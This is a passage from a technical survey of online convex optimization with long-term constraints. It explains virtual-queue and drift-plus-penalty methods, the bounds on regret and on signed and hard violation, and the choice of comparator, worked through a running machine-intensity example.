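The regret exponent comes from the step sizes, which add up to order T^{1−β} for the action and T^β for the multiplier. The violation exponent follows from the template with α = β, since the leak terms add up to order T^{1−β}. Setting β = 2/3 gives T^{2/3} for both regret and signed violation, and β = 3/4 gives a regret of T^{3/4} and a signed violation of T^{5/8}. The algorithm does not need to know the horizon T, but the variant with a margin does because the margin depends on T. At β = 2/3, this variant has a regret of O(T^{2/3}) and no signed violation.

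In Jenatton and colleagues' experiments, the exponents were a poor guide to performance. One task was to track 8 × 8 matrices with non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1, which takes 96 linear constraints. Over 1,000 rounds, mirror prox reduced its regret and violation more slowly than the new method, although both have the same exponents. Jenatton and colleagues suspect this is because the mirror prox guarantee requires many more rounds, about 150 million for 96 constraints. On two classification tasks, the original gradient method had higher regret despite its better regret exponent (1/2 against 2/3). Its prescribed steps were 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so its actions never got near the boundary where the best solutions lay.

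### A price that never falls

Two later algorithms reduced the violation to far below T^{2/3} while keeping regret at O(√T). *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and O(1) Constraint Violations* (Yu and Neely, 2016) uses a running balance of past violations as the multiplier and reduces the signed total to a constant when Slater's condition holds. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) modifies that algorithm to bound hard violation without requiring Slater's condition. The table gives the orders for general convex losses.

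| Algorithm | Constraints | Regret | Violation | Which total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues, gradient steps | Convex | T^{1/2} | T^{3/4} | Signed |
| The same with a margin | Convex, slope at least ρ | T^{3/4} | 0 | Signed |
| Mahdavi and colleagues, mirror prox | Linear | T^{2/3} | T^{2/3} | Signed |
| Jenatton and colleagues | Convex | T^{max(β, 1−β)} | T^{1−β/2} | Signed |
| Yuan and Lamperski | Convex | T^{max(β, 1−β)} | T^{1−β/2} | Hard |
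| Yu and Neely | Convex, Slater's condition | T^{1/2} | Constant | Signed |
| Yi and colleagues | Convex | T^{max(β, 1−β)} | T^{(1−β)/2} | Hard |

At β = 1/2, Yi and colleagues have a hard violation of order T^{1/4}. Over a million rounds T^{1/4} is about 32, whereas T^{3/4} is about 32,000. Their algorithm keeps a running total of the breaches alone, so slack never reduces it:

q_t = q_{t−1} + γ[g(x_t)]_+.

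Here γ is a scaling factor of order T^{β/2}, not a margin. The next action is the point x of X that minimizes

a⟨∇f_t(x_t), x⟩ + aγ(q_t + γ[g(x_t)]_+)·[g(x)]_+ + ‖x − x_t‖²,

where a is a step size of order T^{−β}. The price on violation is γ(q_t + γ[g(x_t)]_+), which counts the latest breach twice.

By definition, q_T is γ times the hard violation. The analysis shows that q_T² is at most of order T, again because of the floor −FT on regret. So q_T is at most of order √T, and dividing by γ gives a hard violation of order T^{(1−β)/2}. The same crude floor loosens the bound much less here because the algorithm multiplies each violation by γ before adding it to the total.

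On the machine over 10,000 rounds, with a = 0.01 and γ² = 50, the intensity rises from standstill to 1/2 in 100 rounds. It then exceeds the limit for five rounds, by at most 0.0075, before returning to exactly 1/2 and staying there. The hard violation is about 0.03, compared with over 1,000 for the earlier algorithm. By the time the intensity returns to 1/2, the penalty on violation has passed 1, the slope of the loss, and it can't decrease, so the algorithm has in effect found a fixed penalty above the threshold G/ρ by itself.

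For strongly convex losses, Yi and colleagues reduce both regret and hard violation to O(log T), without knowing the horizon. They tried and failed to prove a constant bound on hard violation under Slater's condition, because their method replaces g with [g]_+, which cannot satisfy that condition. A second algorithm runs several copies of the first with different step sizes and combines their actions. It competes with a comparator that moves over time, and its hard violation is O(√T).

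Achieving the smaller violation takes more computing time. In the algorithm of Mahdavi and colleagues, each round computes one slope of g and does a rescaling. The update of Yi and colleagues contains the whole function [g(x)]_+, so for a complicated constraint each round requires solving an optimization problem. With linear constraints, this problem is a quadratic program, like the projection. If the two take about the same time, a learner who knows the constraint might as well project, which gives O(√T) regret with no violation in any round.

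## Virtual queues and the drift-plus-penalty method

A learner cannot project onto a constraint it has not seen yet, so when the constraint changes from round to round, penalizing violation does more than save computing time. Neely and Yu (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints*, and Yu, Neely and Wei (2017), in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*, set the penalty with a virtual queue, a running balance of past violation. Yu and Neely, in work from 2016 published in a journal in 2020, used a variant of the queue to bound the signed violation of a fixed constraint by a constant. All three violation bounds are on the signed total and rely on Slater's condition.

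### A running balance

The queue starts at Q_1 = 0 and changes after each round:

Q_{t+1} = max(Q_t + g_t(x_t), 0).

This is the formula for the amount missing from Aggarwal's reserve, so the longest queue during a run equals the interval violation. The table shows five rounds for the machine, whose limit is 1/2.

| Round | Intensity | Constraint value | Queue afterwards | Signed total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
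| 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In round 4 the machine has 0.4 of slack but the queue is only 0.3 long, so 0.1 of the slack is lost. As a result, the queue ends at 0.4 while the signed total ends at 0.3.

The queue can never end below the signed total. The larger of two numbers is at least the first of them, so Q_{t+1} ≥ Q_t + g_t(x_t), or

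g_t(x_t) ≤ Q_{t+1} − Q_t.

Summing over all rounds cancels every queue length except the last and the first, which is zero. The total signed violation is therefore at most Q_{T+1}, so it stays small if the learner keeps the queue short.

### Drift plus penalty

The method comes from communication networks. Yu and Neely trace it to Neely's 2003 doctoral thesis on satellite and wireless networks and his 2010 book on queueing systems. In a network, data wait in a queue at each node for transmission, and a controller tries to keep the queues short while using little power. The same mathematics applies to a virtual queue, although nothing waits in it.

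The derivation starts from the potential Q_t²/2, also called a Lyapunov function. Its change in one round is the drift. Since max(a, 0)² is at most a²,

Q_{t+1}²/2 − Q_t²/2 ≤ Q_t·g_t(x_t) + g_t(x_t)²/2.

The last term is at most B²/2, where B bounds the absolute value of the constraint functions. The learner can influence the first term, in which a violation costs more when the queue is long. (This is the reason for the square. With Q_t itself as the potential, a violation would cost the same at any queue length.) Adding the loss with a weight W, which is the penalty in the method's name, gives the quantity to minimize:

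W·f_t(x) + Q_t·g_t(x).

In Neely's networks the controller sees the current cost before acting. An online learner does not, so it uses the latest loss and constraint instead, replaces both by their tangents at x_t, and adds a term that discourages large moves:

x_{t+1} = the point x of X that minimizes W⟨∇f_t(x_t), x − x_t⟩ + Q_t⟨∇g_t(x_t), x − x_t⟩ + α‖x − x_t‖².

The queue then grows or shrinks by the tangent's value at the new action:

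Q_{t+1} = max(Q_t + g_t(x_t) + ⟨∇g_t(x_t), x_{t+1} − x_t⟩, 0).

In this version, the signed violation can exceed the final queue length by at most G times the total distance the action moves. The usual parameters are W = √T and α = T.

### The queue as a multiplier

Completing the square turns the minimization into a projected gradient step:

x_{t+1} = the point of X nearest to x_t − η(∇f_t(x_t) + (Q_t/W)·∇g_t(x_t)), where η = W/(2α).

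This is the same step that Mahdavi and colleagues take, with Q_t/W as the multiplier. Their multiplier and Q_t/W both change by an amount of order 1/√T times the constraint value. Unlike their update, the queue update needs no decay term, because its tangent term accounts for the long steps that a large multiplier causes, which leaves no Q_t² term to cancel.

To see this, note that the function being minimized curves upwards like α‖x‖². Its value at any other point z of X is therefore higher than at x_{t+1} by at least α‖z − x_{t+1}‖². Combining this with the drift bound, and using convexity to replace the tangents at z by f_t(z) and g_t(z), gives

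drift + W(f_t(x_t) − f_t(z)) ≤ C + Q_t·g_t(z) + α(‖z − x_t‖² − ‖z − x_{t+1}‖²).

With the usual parameters, C = (B + GD)²/2 + G²/4. If z is an action u that satisfies the constraint in every round, Q_t·g_t(u) is never positive, so we can drop it. Summing over all rounds then gives a regret of at most (C + D²)√T, without requiring Slater's condition. For the machine over 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 240.

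When the machine starts from standstill, the multiplier takes about 350 rounds to reach 1. The intensity then swings between standstill and full speed, with each swing taking about 890 rounds, and the swings never die out because there is no leak to damp them. After 10,000 rounds the signed violation is about 20, compared with just under 500 for the algorithm with a leak, but the hard violation is about 1,600, compared with a little over 1,000.

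### How a margin shortens the queue

The regret bound says nothing about the length of the queue. For that, let z be an action x̂ that keeps every constraint with a margin ε, so that g_t(x̂) ≤ −ε in all rounds. If F is again the largest possible difference between two losses in one round, the inequality becomes

drift ≤ C + WF − εQ_t + α(‖x̂ − x_t‖² − ‖x̂ − x_{t+1}‖²).

The losses can raise the potential by at most WF per round, regardless of the queue's length. The margin lowers it by εQ_t, which grows with the queue, so a long enough queue must shrink.

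The distance term complicates this, because in a single round it could be as large as αD², or T·D². Over consecutive rounds, however, the distances cancel except for the first and the last. In a block of √T rounds the term therefore adds at most √T·D² per round on average. If the queue stays above

θ = ((F + D²)√T + C)/ε

throughout such a block, the downward pull wins and the queue ends the block shorter than it began. In the meantime it can grow by at most B + GD per round. It therefore never gets much longer than θ + (B + GD)√T, which is of order √T/ε. Each move of the action is then of order 1/(ε√T), so the moves add up to order √T/ε as well, and so does the bound on signed violation. For the machine, whose margin is 1/2, the queue can reach at most about 550. In the run above, it peaks at about 170.

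The factor 1/ε arises because the pull is only ε per unit of queue, so halving the margin doubles the queue needed to resist the same push from the losses. The practical effect depends on the optimal Lagrange multiplier, because the queue has to reach W times that multiplier before the algorithm weights the constraint correctly. Lowering the machine's limit shrinks the margin but leaves the optimal multiplier at 1, so the guarantee worsens much more than the behaviour. If the constraint function were 0.01(x − 1/2) instead, the margin would be 0.005 and the optimal multiplier 100. The queue would have to reach 10,000 but could grow by only 0.005 per round, so once the machine reached full speed, it would stay there for the rest of the 10,000 rounds.

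### Constraints clipped at zero

Replacing g_t with [g_t]_+ would make the queue accumulate only breaches, a natural way to control hard violation, but it would also remove the negative drift −εQ_t, because a clipped constraint has no margin. The losses can then raise the potential by WF in every round, so after T rounds Q² may be of order T^{3/2} and the queue of order T^{3/4}.

This still gives O(T^{3/4}) hard violation with O(√T) regret, but the violation exponent is the same as the one Mahdavi and colleagues obtained for the signed total. The proof needs slack to improve T^{3/4} to √T, and clipping removes that slack. Yu, Lee and Lee's 2026 algorithm works without slack by subtracting an extra term from the queue in each round.

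### Adversarial and random constraints

The argument above is essentially Neely and Yu's proof for adversarial constraints. They obtain O(√T) for both regret and signed violation, with certainty rather than on average. They require a margin in every round, which is a natural assumption when the learner can always choose to use no power or spend no money. They state their result for a target accuracy δ. After about 1/δ² rounds, the average loss and the average violation are both within a constant times δ of their targets. Restarting the algorithm with twice as many rounds each time gives O(√T) bounds without knowing the horizon in advance.

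Yu, Neely and Wei apply the same method to random constraints, where the comparator u satisfies the constraint only on average. In a single round Q_t·g_t(u) can now be positive. But Q_t depends only on earlier rounds, so it is independent of g_t, and the expected product is

E[Q_t·g_t(u)] = E[Q_t]·E[g_t(u)] ≤ 0.

The regret bound therefore holds in expectation. The losses may be adversarial and may depend on past constraints, as long as they contain no information about future ones.

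Because the margin is also only an average, some rounds may have no action that satisfies the constraint. The queue then shrinks only on average, and an unlucky run of tight limits can lengthen it. Yu, Neely and Wei bound this growth with a lemma about random processes. Suppose a process changes by a bounded amount per round and, whenever it is above some level, is expected to fall over the next t_0 rounds by an amount proportional to t_0. Its expected value then exceeds that level by at most a constant times t_0, and the probability of much larger values decreases exponentially.

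Earlier lemmas of this type used the drift over one round, which would not be enough here because the distance term would make the level of order T. With t_0 = √T, the expected queue, regret and signed violation are all O(√T). With high probability, the regret and signed violation are O(√T log T). The constant in the violation bound grows as 1/ε, apart from a logarithm of 1/ε.

Kim and Lee (2023), in *Stochastic-Constrained Stochastic Optimization with Markovian Data*, drop the assumption that rounds are independent. Their constraints follow a Markov chain, in which each state depends on the one before. The bounds depend on the mixing time τ, roughly the number of rounds after which the starting state has little effect on the chain's distribution. With Slater's condition, regret and signed violation are both of order √(τT), up to logarithmic factors. Without it, and with τ fixed, their method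 has regret of order T^{1−β}, up to logarithmic factors, and signed violation of order T^{(1+β)/2}, for any β up to 1/2. At β = 1/2, these orders are √T and T^{3/4}.

### A constant total for a fixed constraint

When the constraint is fixed and known, Yu and Neely can let the price react much faster. They scale the constraint by γ = T^{1/4} and change the floor of the queue:

Q_{t+1} = max(−γg(x_t), Q_t + γg(x_t)).

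The next action is the point x of X that minimizes

⟨∇f_t(x_t), x − x_t⟩ + (Q_{t+1} + γg(x_t))·γg(x) + α‖x − x_t‖², with α = (G² + 1)√T/2.

After a round with slack, the queue is at least γ times that slack. The weight on constraint violation, Q_{t+1} + γg(x_t), is therefore never negative, so the function the learner minimizes stays convex.

The scaling applies to both the queue and the action, so the penalty weight on the constraint is roughly √T times the total violation so far. In the earlier method, the weight is that total divided by √T. Over 10,000 rounds, the weight reaches 1 when the total violation is 100 in the earlier method and 0.01 in the new one.

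A constraint weight that changes this fast would normally ruin the regret bound, because the drift now contains γ²g(x_t)², which can be of order √T in every round. Yu and Neely cancel this term with the product γg(x_t)·γg(x_{t+1}), which comes from the extra γg(x_t) in the weight. This leaves half the difference between two consecutive squares, which cancels in the sum over rounds, and a term proportional to the squared length of the step, which the α term absorbs. The argument requires g(x_t) and g(x_{t+1}) to be close when the actions are close, which may not hold if the constraint changes between rounds.

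Regret is O(√T), again without Slater's condition. With a margin ε, the queue is at most of order T^{1/4}/ε in every round, and dividing by γ gives a signed violation of at most

2B + ((G² + 1)D²/2 + 2B² + 2GD/√T)/ε.

(The simplified bound in the published theorem has B² where its proof gives 2B².) For the machine, the bound is about 4, whether it runs for ten thousand rounds or a million. In the actual run from standstill, the intensity reaches the limit after 100 rounds, exceeds it by at most 0.0025 and settles at 1/2, with a hard violation below 0.01. The learner needs to know G for the constraint but not how steep the losses are. If it does not know the horizon, it can restart repeatedly, making each run twice as long as the last. Each restart may add another constant to the signed violation, so the bound becomes O(log T).

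The queue is short in every round, so the sum of constraint values over any run of consecutive rounds, not just over all 10,000, is at most about 4 for the machine. This rules out more than eight rounds in a row at full speed. The bound alone would still allow the machine to alternate between standstill and full speed for all 10,000 rounds, with a hard violation of 2,500. Yu and Neely's algorithm cannot do this, because it raises the intensity by at most 0.005 per round.

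### Losses that change slowly

The √T in the regret bound allows for losses that change completely from one round to the next. *Beyond O(√T) Regret for Constrained Online Optimization* (Qiu and Wei, 2020) replaces T with a measure of how much the losses change. For each round, it takes the largest difference, over all actions, between the gradients of the new loss and the previous one. The variation V* is the sum of the squares of these differences. The regret is O(√V*) plus a constant, and the signed violation is still bounded by a constant. V* is at most of order T, so the regret bound is at most of order √T. If the slope of the machine's loss switches between −1 and +1 25 times in 10,000 rounds, each switch adds 4 to V*, so √V* is 10, while √T is 100.

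The method is a form of mirror prox, which Mahdavi and colleagues used for linear constraints. Here the provisional step also uses the previous loss's gradient as a forecast of the new gradient. If the two gradients are nearly the same, the forecast error adds little to the regret.

Both the provisional and the corrected step use only the tangent of the constraint function. This avoids the optimization problem that the learners of Yu and Neely and of Yi and colleagues may have to solve in every round. But Qiu and Wei must assume that the slopes of the losses and constraints change gradually from one action to the next. Their theorem also sets γ from V*, which a learner would have to know or estimate beforehand. The margin now affects both guarantees, because Qiu and Wei's regret bound grows as 1/ε, while Yu and Neely's does not depend on ε.

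## Changing constraints: which fixed action the learner can be compared with

Neely and Yu's bounds for adversarial constraints compare the learner with a fixed action that satisfies the constraint in every round, whereas the learner only has to keep its total violation small. *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) shows that no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best fixed action u that satisfies the constraint in total, so that g_1(u) + … + g_T(u) ≤ 0, although this comparison would seem fairer.

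### A debt that may never be refunded

A small example is enough to prove it. The actions lie between 0 and 1. For the first T/2 rounds the loss is −x and the constraint function is g(x) = x, so each unit of output costs one unit of violation. In the second half the loss is zero whatever the learner does, and the opponent chooses between two continuations:

- With a refund, g(x) = −x in every remaining round. Any fixed action then has a total constraint value of zero, so the comparator is u = 1, with a total loss of −T/2.
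- Without a refund, g(x) = x as before. Only u = 0 satisfies the constraint in total.

Let a be the learner's average action in the first half. It is the same in both cases, because the learner sees the same functions throughout that half. With a refund, the regret is (1 − a)T/2. Without one, the signed violation is at least aT/2, because no action in the second half has a negative constraint value to offset it. The two amounts add to T/2, so one of them is at least T/4, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. If the learner randomizes, the same argument works with the expected value of a.

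The learner has to decide whether to violate the constraint before knowing whether later rounds will offset the violation, while the comparator is chosen with hindsight. Slater's condition would not help, because in the game that Mannor and colleagues use for their proof, one action satisfies the constraint by a large margin in every round. The learner has two actions, here called bold and safe, and the opponent has two moves, here called calm and rough. The bold action always earns 1, but its constraint value is −1 in calm rounds and +1 in rough ones. The safe action always has a constraint value of −1, and it earns 0 in calm rounds and −1 in rough ones.

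The opponent plays rough until the learner's share of bold actions has fallen to 3/4, then plays calm for equally many rounds before starting again. A learner who never lets the share fall that far breaks the constraint by about 1/2 per round or more. If the share does fall that far, half of all rounds have been rough at the end of each cycle, so always playing bold would have satisfied the constraint on average and earned 1 per round. The learner has played bold at most 7/8 of the time, so it has earned at least 1/8 less per round.

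### Feasible in every round

*Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2025) gives this impossibility result as the reason later work restricted the comparator to actions that are feasible in every round, meaning g_t(u) ≤ 0 for every t. In the refund example, only u = 0 meets this condition. A learner that stays at 0 has no regret and no violation, but it misses the T/2 units of output that the refund would have allowed.

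The same loss occurs in a milder case, where the machine's limit is 0.5 in 9,900 rounds and 0.1 in the other 100. A round-wise feasible comparator can run no faster than 0.1, so it produces at most 1,000 units. An action that is feasible in total can run at 0.496 and produce 4,960. A round-wise feasible comparator may not exist, because if standing still breaks the constraint in any round, no action is feasible in every round.

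In exchange for requiring the comparator to satisfy the constraint in every round, the learner can bound hard violation as well as regret. This is impossible in general if the comparator may violate the constraint in some rounds and offset the violation in others. For example, suppose actions lie in [0, 1], with loss −x and g(x) = x in odd rounds, and loss 0 and g(x) = −x in even rounds. The comparator u = 1 violates the constraint in each odd round and offsets the violation in the next round. Regret against u is the sum of 1 − x_t over the odd rounds, and hard violation is the sum of x_t over the same rounds. They add up to T/2, so they cannot both be sublinear in T, even if the learner knows the pattern in advance.

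### Feasible over every window of K rounds

Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues (2019), in *Cautious Regret Minimization*, place a family of comparators between the two extremes. Their comparator must satisfy the constraint in total over every run of K consecutive rounds:

g_s(u) + … + g_{s+K−1}(u) ≤ 0 for every s from 1 to T − K + 1.

K = 1 gives the comparator that is feasible in every round, and K = T gives the one that no learner can match. In the refund example, every K below T still forces u = 0, because the first K rounds contain more cost than refund. Longer windows help when runs of bad rounds are short compared with K. The table gives the comparator's intensity for the machine when the 100 tight rounds are evenly spaced and when they are consecutive.

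| Window length K | Every hundredth round is tight | All tight rounds in one block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.496 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.496 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.496 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

A longer window can also make the comparator worse. Liakopoulos and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who pays prices of 10, 0 and 8 per unit over three rounds, with a budget of 10 per round. The largest affordable purchase is 1 unit per round for K = 1, 2 units for K = 2, but only 5/3 for K = 3, because the longest window contains both expensive rounds. (If one window length is a multiple of another, the longer one always allows at least as much, since its windows split into shorter ones.)

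Their algorithm takes the drift-plus-penalty step of Neely and Yu, with a queue Q_t and a weight W on the losses. As with random constraints, the term Q_t·g_t(u) can be positive in single rounds. Within a window, however, the queue hardly has time to change. If one replaces every Q_t in the window by its value at the start, the error is at most of order K², and what remains is that value times the window's total, which is at most zero. Over T/K windows the errors add up to order KT. The last step of the proof divides by W, so

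regret is O(KT/W + √T) and signed violation is O(√(WT)), for any W between K and T.

The proof does not use Slater's condition. Both bounds are sublinear whenever K grows more slowly than T, but they weaken quickly as K grows. For K = 100 and T = 10,000, a weight of 1,000 gives bounds of 1,100 for regret and about 3,160 for violation, before any constants. For K = T^{0.9}, the best weight gives bounds of order T^{0.95} for regret and T^{0.975} for violation, or about 500,000 and 710,000 over a million rounds.

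In simulations of an advertiser on one website, the comparator that had to satisfy the constraint in every round earned up to 85% less than the one that had to satisfy it only in total. The first must be affordable even at the highest price in the run, which tends to rise with the horizon. But the simulated prices were drawn independently at random, and with such prices a learner can do better than the worst-case results for either comparator suggest.

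### Feasible on average, for random constraints

For random constraints, the usual comparator only has to be feasible on average. Suppose a coin toss in each round of the refund example decides whether g(x) is x or −x, and the losses are unchanged. The expected constraint value is zero for every action, so the comparator is again u = 1, with a total loss of −T/2. This time the learner can match it by playing 1 in every round. Its regret is then zero, and its signed violation is the number of costs minus the number of refunds, typically about √T. The comparator's realized constraint total differs from zero by the same amount.

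The opponent must no longer be free to arrange the rounds. Independent tosses of a fair coin practically never produce 5,000 costs followed by 5,000 refunds, so the learner can reliably use early rounds to predict later ones.

An algorithm for adversarial constraints can also be run on random ones, because an adversary could have chosen any sequence that arises at random. But Yu and colleagues explain that its regret bound applies only to actions that satisfy the constraint with probability 1, which in the coin example means only u = 0. They therefore had to design an algorithm specifically to compete with an action that is feasible on average.

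### The convex-hull benchmark

Mannor and colleagues asked how much reward a learner can guarantee when the opponent can arrange the rounds freely. In their model, the learner and the opponent each have finitely many moves. Let q be the frequencies of the opponent's moves so far, and let r*(q) be the highest average reward that a fixed, possibly randomized action can earn at those frequencies while satisfying the constraint on average. This target is unattainable, so they replace it with the convex hull of r*, which is essentially the highest convex function that never exceeds r*.

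In the game with bold and safe actions, let q be the share of rough rounds. The target r*(q) is 1 up to q = 1/2 and then falls to 0 at q = 1. Its convex hull, the highest convex function below it, is the straight line 1 − q. When half the rounds are rough, the learner can therefore secure 1/2 per round instead of 1. A round-wise feasible action, which must be feasible against every move, plays bold half the time and earns only 1/4. The convex hull is always at least as high as the reward of such an action, because that reward is a straight line in q that stays below r*.

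In the refund example, the convex hull benchmark is as weak as the round-wise feasible comparator. The opponent has three moves: a cost with output, a refund, and a cost without output. If it repeats any one of them in every round, the best feasible reward is zero. A convex function that is at most zero for each pure move is also at most zero for every mixture, so the benchmark is zero whatever mixture the opponent plays.

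To reach the convex hull, the learner forecasts the opponent's next move in every round and plays the best action that would satisfy the constraint if the forecast were right. The forecasts must be calibrated, which means that over the rounds with a forecast near q, the opponent's moves have frequencies near q. In each such group of rounds, the learner then earns about r*(q) and satisfies the constraint on average. Averaging over the groups gives an average reward at least as high as the convex hull. In 2009, nobody knew how to compute calibrated forecasts efficiently. The general theory that Mannor and colleagues draw on gives an error of order t^{−1/3} per round, or T^{2/3} in total, and they thought a total of √T might be possible.

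For a single constraint, no higher continuous function of q is attainable. The opponent prevents it by starting with the phase in which extra violation would add the most reward. The learner would benefit from exceeding the constraint then, but cannot be sure of offsetting the excess in later phases. Holding back some of the allowed violation for later doesn't help either, because it would add less reward there. The refund example has the same order, with all the output in the first half.

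The problem disappears when the opponent's moves do not affect the constraint, because the feasible actions are then the same for every q. That makes r* a maximum of linear functions of q, so it is already convex and the benchmark does not have to be weakened. This is why the choice of comparator was not an issue for fixed constraints.

### A fraction of the best reward

Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints*, keep the comparator that is feasible in total and ask only for a fraction of its reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and constraint values between −1 and 1. Their parameter ρ is the largest margin for which Slater's condition holds, with randomized strategies x allowed. For adversarial constraints,

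ρ = the maximum over x of the smallest value of −g_{t,i}(x), over all rounds t and constraints i.

If OPT is the comparator's total reward, their algorithm earns at least

(ρ/(1 + ρ))·OPT − Õ(√T/ρ),

with a signed violation of Õ(√T/ρ), provided that it knows a lower bound on ρ of the right size.

The fraction comes from a simple mixture, which Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, use to explain it. Put weight ρ/(1 + ρ) on the comparator and 1/(1 + ρ) on the strategy with margin ρ. In any round the comparator's constraint value is at most 1 and the other's is at most −ρ, so the mixture's value is at most

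(ρ/(1 + ρ))·1 − (1/(1 + ρ))·ρ = 0.

The mixture is thus feasible in every round, and since rewards are never negative, it earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the comparator's reward. For convex problems, any algorithm with sublinear regret against round-wise feasible actions therefore earns the same fraction, up to its regret. Sinha and Vaze's algorithm does so without knowing ρ, and it also bounds hard violation. The method of Castiglioni and colleagues also covers non-convex problems and learners who see only the reward and constraint values of the action they played.

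The guaranteed fraction can be small, and it is at most 1/2, which requires ρ = 1. In the refund example ρ is 0, so the guarantee is empty. For the machine with 100 tight rounds, standing still has a margin of 0.1 in the worst round, so the guaranteed fraction is 1/11, or about 451 of 4,960 units. The round-wise feasible comparator produces more than twice as many units.

Their algorithm has two phases. In the first, one learning algorithm picks actions to maximize the reward minus a penalty for violation, and another sets the size of the penalty. The second phase begins if the total violation comes close to the most the learner could remove in the remaining rounds at a rate of ρ per round. From then on, the learner ignores rewards and only reduces violation. When rewards and constraints are both random, the second phase never starts, with high probability. The learner can estimate ρ from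 the first √T rounds if constraints are random, but not if they are adversarial, because the margin may be large at first and shrink later.

### Constraints that are only partly adversarial

A guarantee of 1/11 seems harsh for a machine whose limit changes in only one round out of a hundred. Stradi and colleagues replace the fixed fraction with a bound that depends on how far the constraints are from being stationary. They study multi-armed bandits, in which the learner picks one of finitely many actions, called arms, at random in each round. For one constraint, let ḡ_t be the list of its expected values for all arms in round t. The corruption is

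C = the minimum over fixed lists g of ‖ḡ_1 − g‖_1 + … + ‖ḡ_T − g‖_1,

where ‖·‖_1 adds up the absolute differences over the arms. With several constraints, C is the largest of these sums. It does not depend on the losses, which may be arbitrary.

If the learner sees the constraint values of all arms after each round, both regret and hard violation are Õ(√T + C), and the learner does not need to know C. The comparator is the one that is feasible in total, and the hard violation uses the expected constraint value of the learner's randomized strategy. In the machine example, the two arms are full speed and standstill. A tight round changes each arm's constraint value by 0.4, so C is 100 × 0.8 = 80. The regret bound is then of order 100 + 80 against a comparator that produces 4,960 units. In the refund example, C equals T, so the bound guarantees nothing, as has to be the case.

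The algorithm keeps a set of strategies that look feasible, within a margin of error, given the average of the constraint values so far. Because C is unknown, the comparator can drop out of this set for a while, so the learner uses a form of gradient descent that recovers quickly when the best available strategy changes. If the learner sees only the constraint value of the arm it played, it first needs a phase of uniform exploration. With this feedback, hard violation stays at Õ(√T + C), but regret rises to Õ(√T + C√T), which is sublinear only if the corruption C is well below √T.

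### Comparators that change over time

The comparator can also be a sequence u_1, …, u_T in which each action only has to satisfy its own round's constraint. In the machine example, this comparator runs at 0.5 in ordinary rounds and at 0.1 in tight ones. It produces 4,960 units, as much as the fixed action that is feasible in total, and never breaks a limit. In the refund example, it still produces nothing because it has to stay idle in the first half.

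A learner cannot follow a comparator that jumps around freely, so regret bounds depend on its path length P, the sum of the distances ‖u_{t+1} − u_t‖. The proof for projected gradient descent shows how. Each move of the comparator changes the squared distance to the learner's action by at most 2D times the length of the move. Without a constraint, the regret bound becomes

(D² + 2DP)/(2η) + ηG²T/2, or G√((D² + 2DP)T) with the best step size.

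If the machine's tight rounds form one block in the middle, the changing comparator moves twice, P is 0.8, and the bound is about 161. If the tight rounds come at regular intervals, P is about 80 and the bound is about 1,270. The changing comparator is therefore more suitable when the tight rounds form a single block, and the window comparator is more suitable when they are regularly spaced.

Two earlier methods that Castiglioni and colleagues review needed Slater's condition and a slowly changing comparator to handle constraints as well. Sarkar and Sinha obtain bounds that adapt to the path length, which the learner need not know in advance. *Universal Dynamic Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (Supantha and Sinha, 2026) allows arbitrary losses and constraints and does not require any action to be feasible in all rounds. One of its two algorithms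 projects onto the constraint sets and has the optimal regret bound. The other avoids these projections and has the better violation bound when the environment changes rapidly.

*A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (2025) combines a changing comparator with long-term budget balance. It divides the horizon into separate windows of w rounds. The comparator may choose a new distribution over actions in each window but must spend its budget at an even pace. The best possible regret is of order T/√w + √(wT), up to logarithms. The first term becomes linear in T when windows are very short, because the comparator changes too often, and the second becomes linear when the window length is close to T. At w = √T, both terms are of order T^{3/4}.

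## Exponential penalties and the square-root bounds on regret and violation

*Online Convex Optimization with Hard Constraints* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gave the best bounds before 2024 for adversarial constraints without Slater's condition, with O(√T) regret and O(T^{3/4}) hard violation against a comparator that is feasible in every round. According to Sinha and Vaze, the method replaces the tangent of the latest constraint in Neely and Yu's step with the whole function [g_t(x)]_+, so the learner has to solve an optimization problem in every round, and its queue adds up breaches without subtracting slack. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Lekeufack and Jordan, 2024) also credits the method with constant violation when the constraint is fixed.

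Sinha and Vaze reduce hard violation to O(√T log T) and keep regret at O(√T). Their algorithm computes two gradients and one projection onto X per round. The proof is short enough to give in full.

### What a fixed weight achieves

Without losses, the learner could simply run projected gradient descent on the functions [g_t(x)]_+. These functions sum to zero for a comparator that is feasible in every round, so the learner's regret against it equals the learner's hard violation, and the usual GD√T bound applies.

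With losses, the learner can run gradient descent on f_t(x) + w[g_t(x)]_+ for a fixed weight w. The slopes are at most (1 + w)G, which gives

regret + w·(hard violation) ≤ (1 + w)GD√T.

Regret is therefore at most of order w√T when w is large. Since regret can be as low as −GDT, hard violation is at most of order √T + T/w. A weight of T^{1/4} makes both bounds of order T^{3/4}. A weight of √T would reduce the violation bound to order √T but make the regret bound linear in T. A weight that starts small and rises only as violations accumulate avoids this tradeoff.

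### The algorithm

To keep the constants simple, we divide all losses and constraint functions by 2GD and write f_t and g_t for the scaled functions until the end of the proof. Their slopes are at most 1/(2D), so the losses of two actions differ by at most 1/2. The learner starts with Q_0 = 0. Round t goes as follows.

1. The learner plays x_t and sees f_t and g_t.
2. It adds the breach to the running total: Q_t = Q_{t−1} + [g_t(x_t)]_+.
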